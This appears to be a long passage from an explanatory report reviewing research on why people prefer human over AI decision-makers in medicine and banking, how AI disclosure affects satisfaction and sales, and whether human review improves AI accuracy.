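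*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports similar experiments about judges who assess whether a defendant will reoffend, recruiters who watch video interviews and radiologists who read scans, with about 400 people in each experiment. The table combines their ratings with those from the skin cancer experiment, taken from a conference poster by Cadario (2020), all on a scale from 1 to 7.

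| Decision | Human, no explanation yet | Algorithm, no explanation yet | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video job interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| Skin cancer | 5.08 | 3.99 | 4.52 | 3.83 |

For the MRI scan, the gap between human and algorithm shrank from 1.52 points to 0.33 after people tried to explain the diagnosis. For skin cancer it shrank much less, from 1.09 to 0.69. This difference may be partly because the skin cancer experiment asked the same people twice, and they may have wanted to appear consistent. But the smaller drop could also mean that people have some real knowledge of what a doctor does, such as looking at a mole's shape and color.

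Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does much the same. In one experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 points for the other participants. The writing exercise made no clear difference to the drop for the algorithm.

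To test whether the illusion affects what people choose, Cadario and colleagues showed some participants a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm recognises skin cancer, then asked how likely they would be to use the service. In one version, the diagram reduced the preference for the doctor from 0.57 points to 0.01. In another, the preference fell from 1.08 points to 0.58, so about half of it was unrelated to understanding, or at least to any gap in understanding that a diagram could fix. The diagram made people more willing to use the algorithm without making them less willing to see a doctor.

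The researchers also bought Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. An advertisement that mentioned checking a mole's shape, size and color drew clicks from 6.36% of the people who saw it, compared with 3.29% for one without those details. Clicks are more persuasive evidence than ratings because they are actual behavior. But they don't show that anyone used the app instead of seeing a doctor, and the more detailed advertisement may have just looked more professional.

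### Someone who can make an exception and answer for it

A customer may value having a human involved even if she thinks the software is accurate, understands how it works and expects it to treat her fairly. Ana's bank may have a sound rule against lending to people with two recent missed payments, but she wants someone with the authority to exempt her from it, and someone who must answer for the decision if it is wrong. These are separate wishes, because a complaints department can be accountable for a refusal without having the power to reverse it.

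The best experimental evidence on exceptions comes from later work by Dietvorst and colleagues. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' test results and told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% chose it, and when they could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

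A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. When the predictions were fixed, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. Those allowed to move a prediction by up to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average. They also predicted more accurately than people who had to choose between the fixed model and their own predictions, because more of them used the model.

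The participants could modify the predictions themselves, so the finding doesn't show that a bank needs only an employee with token power to intervene. Ana can't adjust her own credit score, and an officer's freedom to change it by a trivial amount would do nothing for her. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred to be able to modify predictions from another person, so the wish for control isn't special to algorithms. A customer might be just as unhappy with a human agent who can't depart from a script.

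In medicine, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested whether a human check increases trust. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects irregular heartbeats. The labels varied in eight ways, and for each pair participants picked the device they would trust or accept. Saying that the patient's own clinician had verified the results clearly helped, as did high accuracy, regulatory approval and an explanation of what the AI added to usual care. Each of these four made people between 14.1% and 19.3% more likely to trust the device.

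The participants came from a register of research volunteers, who probably think better of medicine than most people do. The label also combined several reasons for wanting a clinician. A clinician who verifies a result may catch an error, knows the patient, and takes some responsibility for what happens next. Zhu and colleagues show that the combination works, but their experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. In the British experiment with pairs of AI projects, human responsibility was the most popular safeguard, which suggests that responsibility has some appeal of its own.

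For the Dutch study *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) surveyed 3,915 people from a probability-based panel. People who were more confident that physicians can tell AI content from human content were more likely to see automated decisions in health care as helpful and fair. Westerbeek and colleagues conclude that these views depend more on trust in professionals than on trust in the technology, but this is a stronger claim about the human role than their figures support.

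The relationships are weak, however. A person whose confidence in physicians was one standard deviation above average rated automated decisions 0.12 standard deviations more helpful, all else equal. Familiarity with AI was more strongly related to perceived helpfulness, at 0.18. Recognising AI-written text is also a different skill from noticing that a diagnosis is wrong, and neither skill gives a physician the authority to overrule it. The study supports only the conclusion that people who think well of clinicians' ability to deal with AI also tend to think slightly better of the AI.

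### Empathy

Patients may want a human because they want someone to care about what is happening to them. Sympathy can comfort them even if it doesn't change their treatment, and a patient who feels listened to may mention a symptom that changes the diagnosis.

The experiment on AI clinics offers some support. Respondents' odds of choosing the AI clinic were 27% higher if its staff would listen carefully to their lifestyle, values and goals in a 45-minute interview. That increase would raise a share of 42% to about 48%. But empathy and uniqueness are hard to separate here, because respondents may have liked the prospect of a long conversation with a human, and the interview would also let a patient explain what is unusual about her case.

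Castelo and colleagues tested whether people would rely on software more if they thought it had humanlike abilities. They told some participants that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Among participants who weren't told this, reliance on algorithms was 0.22 for subjective tasks and about 0.4 for objective ones. Reading about these abilities raised reliance for subjective tasks to about the same level as for objective ones. In 2019 participants largely had to accept such claims without seeing evidence, but anyone can now ask a chatbot for a poem or for sympathy.

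Well-worded sympathy from AI may not be enough for patients. Sun and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which AI replies could make people feel heard, but telling people that AI wrote the replies weakened the effect. A sympathetic message from a nurse shows that another person has spent time on the patient, which a message from software can't show, however well it is worded.

Empathy probably explains more of the demand for humans in health care than in banking. Customers who contact a business mostly want their problem solved and care less about friendliness. There are exceptions, though. A widow closing her husband's account, for example, could be hurt by a correct answer in the wrong tone.

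### Suspicion about who gains

Customers may also judge software by why they think a company uses it. A bank that replaces its phone staff with a chatbot saves on wages whether or not the chatbot works well. An insurer that automates refusals saves money on each claim it doesn't pay. Customers who see this may distrust the software without having a view on its accuracy, and may want a human as evidence that the company is still willing to spend money on them.

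The experimental support for this explanation is indirect. In the study of AI clinics, the odds of choosing the AI rose by 25% when people's own physician said that they had been recommending the clinic to all their patients for some time and that appointments were available. A physician has a duty to the patient, so the recommendation may have eased suspicion, but people also tend to accept whichever option someone presents as normal. In the smartwatch experiment, patients responded well to information on how the AI would improve their care. That information would reassure someone worried about cost-cutting, but it is also useful to people without that worry.

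Researchers could directly test whether suspicion of a company's motives makes people want humans by describing the same software to everyone and varying only the company's reason for adopting it. They might tell half the participants that a clinic wants to shorten waiting times, and the other half that it wants to employ fewer receptionists. If the second group asked for humans more often, suspicion of the motive would be the likely cause.

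The explanation also has a weakness. A human claims reviewer works for the insurer that uses the software and may have targets to meet. People who distrust the company should distrust its staff as well, unless they think a person is more likely to make an exception to a harsh rule. In that case they value the reviewer's discretion, and they value it more because they distrust the company.

### Does sensitive information create the preference?

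People may want to discuss their medical records and bank statements with a human because this information is sensitive. Sensitivity could explain the preference in three ways, each leading to different predictions: the subject is embarrassing, the data could leak or be misused, or a mistake would have serious consequences.

Embarrassment can make people prefer a machine. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was controlling it. *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2023) found that people who had to obtain medicine for a sexually transmitted disease felt less judged by a robot than by a human, and preferred the robot.

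These findings create a problem for human oversight. The interviewer on the screen was the same in both conditions, so it was the belief that nobody was watching that put people at ease. If a clinic tells patients that a nurse reads every chat, some might be less willing to talk. For embarrassing subjects, it may be best to have a human join the conversation only when the patient asks.

Risks to their data give people little reason to prefer either a human or an automated service. *Why AI Monitoring Faces Resistance*, an article on AI that monitors patients, lists intrusion into privacy and insecure medical data among the reasons earlier researchers gave for resistance. Pew found that about half of Americans expect AI to make health information less private. But a human bank agent types what a customer tells him into a computer, where much the same hackers could reach it, and he can also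 gossip about it. The customer has a privacy reason to choose him only if the automated service copies her data to another company or keeps it for training.

Privacy has played a small role in experiments. In the smartwatch study, information about data privacy influenced patients less than information about accuracy or a clinician's oversight. The labels described only two ways of sharing data, one that required the patient's agreement and one that let her opt out. A label that mentioned selling data to advertisers might have had a larger effect. After accounting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues also found that concern about privacy didn't predict how much people wanted to delegate to AI.

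Serious consequences remain the most likely reason for wanting a human with sensitive matters. The table sets out what all this predicts for Ana.

| Ana's task | Embarrassing | Data risk | Harm from a mistake | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a rash | Yes | Some | Usually small | Software, with a human on request |
| Resetting her bank password | No | High | Small if the bank acts quickly | Whichever is secure and fast |
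| Disputing a $900 charge | No | Some | Large | Human |
| Explaining missed loan payments | Yes | Some | Large | Software to take the details, human to decide |
| Changing the dose of a heart medicine | No | Some | Very large | Human decides |

Lorikeet's poll fits two of these predictions. Most people were fine with AI help in resetting a password, but fewer than a third were fine with it for a disputed charge. A password protects everything in a bank account, so if sensitive data alone made people want a human, password resets should have been among the last tasks they would leave to software.

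A borrower who has missed loan payments may find it less embarrassing to type that she lost her job to an automated system than to tell a stranger, but still want a person to decide whether to give her more time. If a survey asked whether she wanted "a human for sensitive financial matters", she could give only one answer for both situations.

### Which causes could better technology remove?

More accurate software should reduce the preference for humans, since people in the medical experiments moved towards the AI when it had the better record. It won't remove the preference entirely. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the models were better than people, but participants abandoned them because they weren't perfect. Even if developers make mistakes rarer, a wrongly stopped treatment will still be irreversible. Developers can design software to pause before an irreversible step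 so that a human has time to review it.

People should also feel less like an average case as software takes in more of a patient's history or a borrower's explanation. Where the worry is reasonable, test results for people of the same age, sex and background would help. Where it is mistaken, different wording may be enough, since describing care as personalised removed the resistance in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues. This is slightly alarming for patients, because a hospital can easily change the description without changing the software.

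Explanations are easy to provide, and the skin cancer diagrams suggest that they can close some or all of the gap in willingness to use an algorithm. But the diagrams raised people's *sense* of understanding, which can be mistaken. A chatbot that gives fluent reasons for refusing a loan might leave a customer with the same false confidence that people now have in human experts, making her less likely to challenge a mistake.

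Privacy depends partly on technology and partly on how the company behaves. Encryption, or software that runs on the patient's own phone, can reduce the risk of a leak. But the company's managers decide whether to reuse the data for another purpose, and patients have to rely on their promises or on the law.

Software can already write sympathetic messages, and it will probably improve. Organisations could also let it make exceptions, such as giving a borrower another month when she uploads a hospital letter. But it can't bear the consequences of a bad decision, because it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate anyone. Accountability therefore requires a person or a company to answer for its decisions, however accurate it becomes.

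Suspicion about motives could even grow as the technology improves, because a bank whose chatbot works well has a reason to dismiss the phone staff it had to keep when the chatbot often failed. Customers who think the aim was always to save money will see the dismissals as proof.

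## Do people act on the preference they state?

A quarter of American adults use AI chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, but very few say they want AI to make diagnoses on its own. These findings are compatible, because asking a chatbot at home is a different choice from accepting one in place of a doctor. Better evidence of whether people act on their stated preference comes from experiments that change only who people think wrote a message, and from companies' records of what customers did after dealing with a human or a machine.

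### Who asks chatbots about health?

In June 2026 Pew asked Americans about eight health reasons for using a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of all adults use chatbots for at least one of these reasons. The percentage for each reason depends on which group is counted, so the table shows it for three groups. The first column covers all 3,488 adults surveyed. The second, from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), covers the 1,919 who use chatbots for any purpose. The third covers those who use chatbots for health, and is the first column divided by 34%.

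| Reason for using a chatbot | All adults | Chatbot users | Chatbot health users (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| To find the cause of symptoms | 25% | 50% | 74% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% | 44% | 65% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% | 43% | 65% |
| To learn more about a diagnosis | 22% | 42% | 65% |
| To understand lab results | 20% | 39% | 59% |
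| To ask about something they are uncomfortable discussing | 18% | 35% | 53% |
| To decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 29% | 44% |

Eighteen percent of adults, and about half of the people who use chatbots for health, discuss uncomfortable subjects with a chatbot. We would expect this from the experiments on embarrassment.

Other surveys covered shorter periods and got lower figures. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The West Health–Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. About one in four had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days, as Swenson and Sanders (2026) report in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*. These results are consistent, since someone who asks a chatbot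 about health twice a year will usually not have done so in the past month.

Some people ask AI about their health but distrust its answers. Among the recent users in the Gallup survey, about a third trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Recent users made up one in four adults, which suggests that 8% or 9% of all adults had recently used AI this way despite distrusting it. Pew's health users were more positive, but Pew asked them how helpful the information was. Nearly all (94%) found it at least somewhat helpful, though only 46% called it very or extremely helpful. A person can find an answer helpful without trusting it, for example because it tells her what to ask the doctor.

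EBRI, a research institute that studies employee benefits, reported in *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI as Much as or More Than* (2026) that nearly half of privately insured adults said they trust AI health tools as much as their health care provider, or more. This figure combines people who trust AI more with people who trust both equally, and the second group includes people who have little trust in either. Providers were still the most trusted source in the same survey.

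### Choosing a chatbot and being given one

A patient who asks a chatbot about her lab results on a Friday evening would otherwise have to wait until Monday. She can ignore the answer if it seems wrong, and she will see her doctor anyway. But if her clinic replaces its nurse line with a chatbot, she hasn't chosen to use it and may not be able to reach a person instead.

Choices reveal preferences, as economists say, but only among the options a person had. Ana's use of a chatbot on Friday evening shows that she prefers it to two days of worry, but it doesn't show whether she prefers it to a nurse.

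Most people who use AI for health information seem to use it alongside doctors. In KFF's survey, according to Swenson and Sanders, about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year and about three in ten from AI, so at least one in ten had done both. The Gallup survey found that majorities of recent users had consulted AI before seeing a doctor or after an appointment.

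Some people, though, turn to AI because a doctor is hard to reach or too expensive. Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours, about three in ten did not want to pay for a visit, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider in the past. KFF found that younger and lower-income people were more likely to turn to AI because they couldn't afford care or had trouble getting it. Pew's October results showed that lower-income adults are also about half as likely as higher-income adults to be comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis. Some of the people who like medical AI least may therefore be using it because they have no good alternative, and a company would be wrong to take their use as approval.

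People may also judge advice more favorably when they sought it out. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, suggest that users who write and refine their own questions can feel they have worked out the answer themselves. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because participants only read other people's conversations.

### Identical advice under different labels

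To find out how much the source itself matters, researchers have to hold price, waiting time and quality constant. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by giving all participants the same four short exchanges, in which someone asked a medical question online, for example about giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them. A third of the participants read that a physician had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a physician and AI had worked together.

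The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Those who saw the AI label rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than those who saw the physician label. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

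A second experiment, with 1,230 people in Britain, gave similar results and added a question about willingness to follow the advice. The AI label lowered that willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations, which could matter a good deal if people acted accordingly. For example, if half of patients would have a colonoscopy on a physician's advice, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 38% of patients.

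But the only measure of participants' behavior showed no clear preference for physicians over AI. At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who saw the physician label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for the two together. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points, but it would have detected a very large drop in interest. Saving a link is also a weak test because it takes little effort and people may do it out of curiosity.

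More troubling for anyone who relies on the polls, the label naming both a physician and AI did no better than the AI label, even though "AI with a final human review" was a very popular answer in Pew's survey. One possible reason is that each participant in the experiment saw only one label and may have noticed the word "AI" and little else. Pew's respondents could compare reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, which makes the value of a review obvious.

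ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and in 2024 many people had hardly used a chatbot. But the label still had an effect in July 2025, when Landrum and colleagues gave 1,502 US adults from an opt-in panel the same advice, attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

| Supposed source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient follow it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
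| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

People cared more about whether the advice matched their expectations than about whether it came from the nurse or ChatGPT. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.40 on whether the patient should follow it, and accurate advice that went against common sense scored 3.12, a difference almost twice the one between the nurse and ChatGPT. The preference for the nurse was no stronger for chest pain than for a question about eating eggs, which is surprising if people want a human because of danger.

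Both experiments may understate the effect, because participants judged advice given to someone else. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the care was for another person, so people might react more strongly to a message about their own chest pain.

Telling people that a doctor uses AI can affect their opinion of the doctor as well as the advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, and about 3.15 when it was used for diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated the physician as slightly less competent and empathetic, even when AI was used only for administration.

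### Replies to patients' messages

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) measured whether patients like messages drafted by AI and how they react when told that AI wrote them. In late 2023, the researchers sent hypothetical patient messages and replies to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 people responded. The patient's message was about a refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, which came with no note about authorship or with a note, sometimes false, naming the clinician or AI as the author.

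| | Satisfied with the reply |
|---|---|
| *Actual author* | |
| AI | 85.0% |
| Physician | 75.6% |
| *Author named in the note* | |
| Clinician | 82.0% |
| No note | 81.0% |
| AI | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for people felt. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming the physician. This drop didn't depend on who had actually written the reply, so a correctly labeled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a correctly labeled physician's reply.

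Disclosing the use of AI leaves about four more patients in every hundred dissatisfied or undecided. The better text more than makes up for this, so a hospital could disclose AI use without lowering satisfaction overall. The researchers found no clear difference between a refill request and a message about possible cancer, though they had expected people to mind AI less in the refill request.

These patients had volunteered to advise the hospital, and most were well educated, so others may react differently. The AI's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain its advantage better than skill does. An earlier study, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, also found higher satisfaction with AI's replies and suggested that clinicians' extreme brevity was part of the reason. Doctors might do as well as the software if they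 had five minutes for each message, but few have that much time.

### Sales calls and debt collection

In finance, researchers have observed what people do with their own money. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, analysed an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls offering a loan renewal from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't disclose what it was sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the chatbot identified itself as one before the conversation.

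This effect is much larger than those in the medical experiments. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Prior experience with AI softened the reaction, so it may well be weaker now than in 2019. Revealing the chatbot later reduced sales less, but customers presumably want the information so they can act on it, and later disclosure gives them less chance to do so.

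However, the fall in sales doesn't prove that customers wanted a human. These were unsolicited calls, and many people find it more awkward to refuse a friendly person than a machine. Some customers who thought the caller was human may have bought partly out of politeness. If so, disclosure made it easier for customers to turn down a loan they didn't want.

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to collect late payments. The data run from 2021 to 2023. The AI was primitive by today's standards. It followed a script, sorted borrowers' answers into seven types and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice.

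The lender ran an experiment on a random 10% of larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers for the first five days before humans took over, while humans called the other half from the start. By day 5, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the AI group. Once humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, and then barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

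The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI permanently, so Choi and colleagues could also compare borrowers just below that limit with borrowers just above it. In this comparison, AI was 9 points behind after about a month and 5 points behind after a year. Part of this gap may be because the human callers phoned two to four times as often in the first 25 days.

In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The AI was also worse at conversation, so the study can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of poor conversation skills. Luo and colleagues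 could separate them because the same chatbot made the disclosed and undisclosed calls.

Banks could keep human staff on the phones, and there is evidence that conversation helps. In *Personal Communication in an Automated World*, Laudenbach and Siegel (2025) found that late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank agent were more likely to clear the debt, and less likely to fall behind again, than those who spoke with nobody. They didn't compare the agents with AI.

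These results give lenders a reason to want human callers, but they are much weaker evidence of what borrowers want. A borrower who is short of money might prefer the caller she finds easier to ignore, though ignoring the calls may still harm her because late fees add up and a default can stop her from borrowing elsewhere.

### Trials with newer systems

The large penalty for disclosure may not apply when customers start the conversation themselves and the chatbot is a modern one. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Twenty of the sites, which already had staff answering live chats, randomly assigned visitors to human staff, one of two AI agents or no chat. The AI agents introduced themselves as AI. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who dealt with the vendor's AI bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared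 with 11.20% of those who dealt with staff. The result rules out a shortfall of more than 7%, let alone one of 80%.

One reason for caution is that Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the AI agent. The comparison also covers only people who sent a message, so it leaves out any visitor who disliked AI and typed nothing after reading the greeting. Most of the 100 sites sold goods or travel. On the three that offered financial advice, the AI could only explain services and book consultations with a human adviser.

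In a trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, some customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and the workers took over when it struggled. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. With the agent, chats were shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem within a week. But they gave substantially lower ratings to the chats that were suitable for AI.

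The ratings fell even though the behaviour that would indicate an unsolved problem hardly changed. Perhaps the AI solved as many problems but was less pleasant to talk to. However, customers rated only 17% of chats, and the researchers didn't vary the label, so we can't tell from the lower ratings whether people disliked AI as such or the way this one talked.

Current voice systems have done well in at least one high-stakes setting, job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in which applicants interviewed by AI agents were 12% more likely to receive job offers, and more of them started work and stayed. The AI's interviews were more consistent and collected more useful information. But applicants have a strong reason to cooperate with any interviewer, while a bank customer disputing a charge may get angry and demand a manager. None of these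 three trials tested AI that handles disputed charges, refuses loans or advises patients.

### Prejudice against machines, or concern about responsibility?

Pew found that most people want to know when AI is involved in their care. Some of them think less of the service once they know. These reactions are consistent, because a person can like a service less after learning that it uses AI and still be glad to have been told.

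Cavalier and colleagues found no clear difference in satisfaction between replies with a clinician's name and replies with no note, probably because patients assume a human wrote to them unless told otherwise. A hospital could therefore avoid the drop in satisfaction by not disclosing its use of AI, at least where the law allows it. But that satisfaction would probably rest partly on the mistaken belief that a human wrote the reply, so the hospital couldn't treat it as consent. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them a little less satisfied. They also consider letting patients choose whether to be told, which would respect each patient's wishes but be difficult to run.

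Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings an anti-AI bias because the words were identical, which seems too harsh. Suppose Ana reads that the shadow on her scan is probably harmless. If her doctor wrote the message, she can infer that he has looked at the scan, knows her history and will have to answer for a mistake. If software wrote it, she has only the words, so it is reasonable for her to give them less weight unless she has evidence that the software is accurate.

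Some direct evidence suggests that people care who is responsible. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their respondents to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The favourite, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This wording discloses that software helped but leaves a named doctor answerable for the message. However, it never mentions AI, which arguably makes it a rather weak disclosure.

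Part of the reaction looks like plain dislike of AI, or suspicion of doctors who use it, because responsibility can't explain all of it. People were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who uses AI for paperwork, even though she is just as responsible for her patients as one who doesn't. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, adding a physician to the label made no clear difference, although it should have reassured anyone who wanted somebody to be accountable.

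Stated preferences are therefore poor predictors of how many people will use an AI service. Someone who tells a pollster she wants a human may still use a chatbot that is quick, free and good enough. Her use of it doesn't show that the stated preference was false, because most people in these studies could close the chat, ignore the advice or see a doctor as well. Heavy chatbot use at a clinic wouldn't prove that patients no longer need a nurse on the phone, because most of those patients could still reach one.

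## Does human oversight deliver what people expect of it?

A human check makes AI decisions more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others, so it doesn't always justify the trust people place in it. People also want a human to make exceptions, take responsibility for the decision and be available when they call. Researchers have studied accuracy far more than these other roles.

### Do humans and AI do better together?

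The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means the human and AI together did better.

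| Human and AI together, compared with | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI clearly helped people, but when the AI was already better than the human, giving the human the final say usually produced worse results than the AI did alone.

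One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software.

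The value of a human check therefore depends on the alternative. If a doctor at Ana's clinic now reads scans alone, adding software will probably help Ana. But if the clinic has software that reads scans better than the doctor, giving the doctor the final say may not help Ana.

Showing people how confident the AI was and explaining its answer are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference in these experiments. The type of task did matter. Combining humans and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and to apparent gains when they created something, such as a text (+0.19, though this could be chance). A nurse who edits an AI's draft reply to a patient may therefore add more than a loan officer who approves or rejects its decisions.

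The experiments are old by the standards of AI. Human involvement lowered accuracy on tasks where software outperformed people, and there are now more such tasks. However, many participants were students or online workers, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the way hospitals and banks use AI.

A trial with practising doctors gave a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use a large language model as well as their normal references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that discusses the trial, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it. Most of that advantage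 disappeared when doctors made the diagnoses with the model's help, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

### What two medical studies from 2026 can show

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* about MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Most medical AI receives all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO works in steps, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. It simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results arrive.

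EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 complex cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study compares physicians with AI but has no group in which physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses. Its figures still give a rough idea of what a reviewer could add. Suppose physicians are as likely to be right about the cases the AI gets wrong as about the others. In 100 complex cases, they would solve about 6 of the 17 that the AI misses and fail on about 53 of the 83 that it solves. Accuracy would rise from 83% to 89% if a physician always knew when to overrule the AI, and fall to 36% if the physician always overruled it. A real reviewer's accuracy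 would be somewhere in this range, but the study doesn't show where.

The physicians also worked alone on simulated cases, without the specialists they might normally consult. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. As described, that study won't test human review either.

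In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The analysis included 105,915 women, about half in each group. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

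Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

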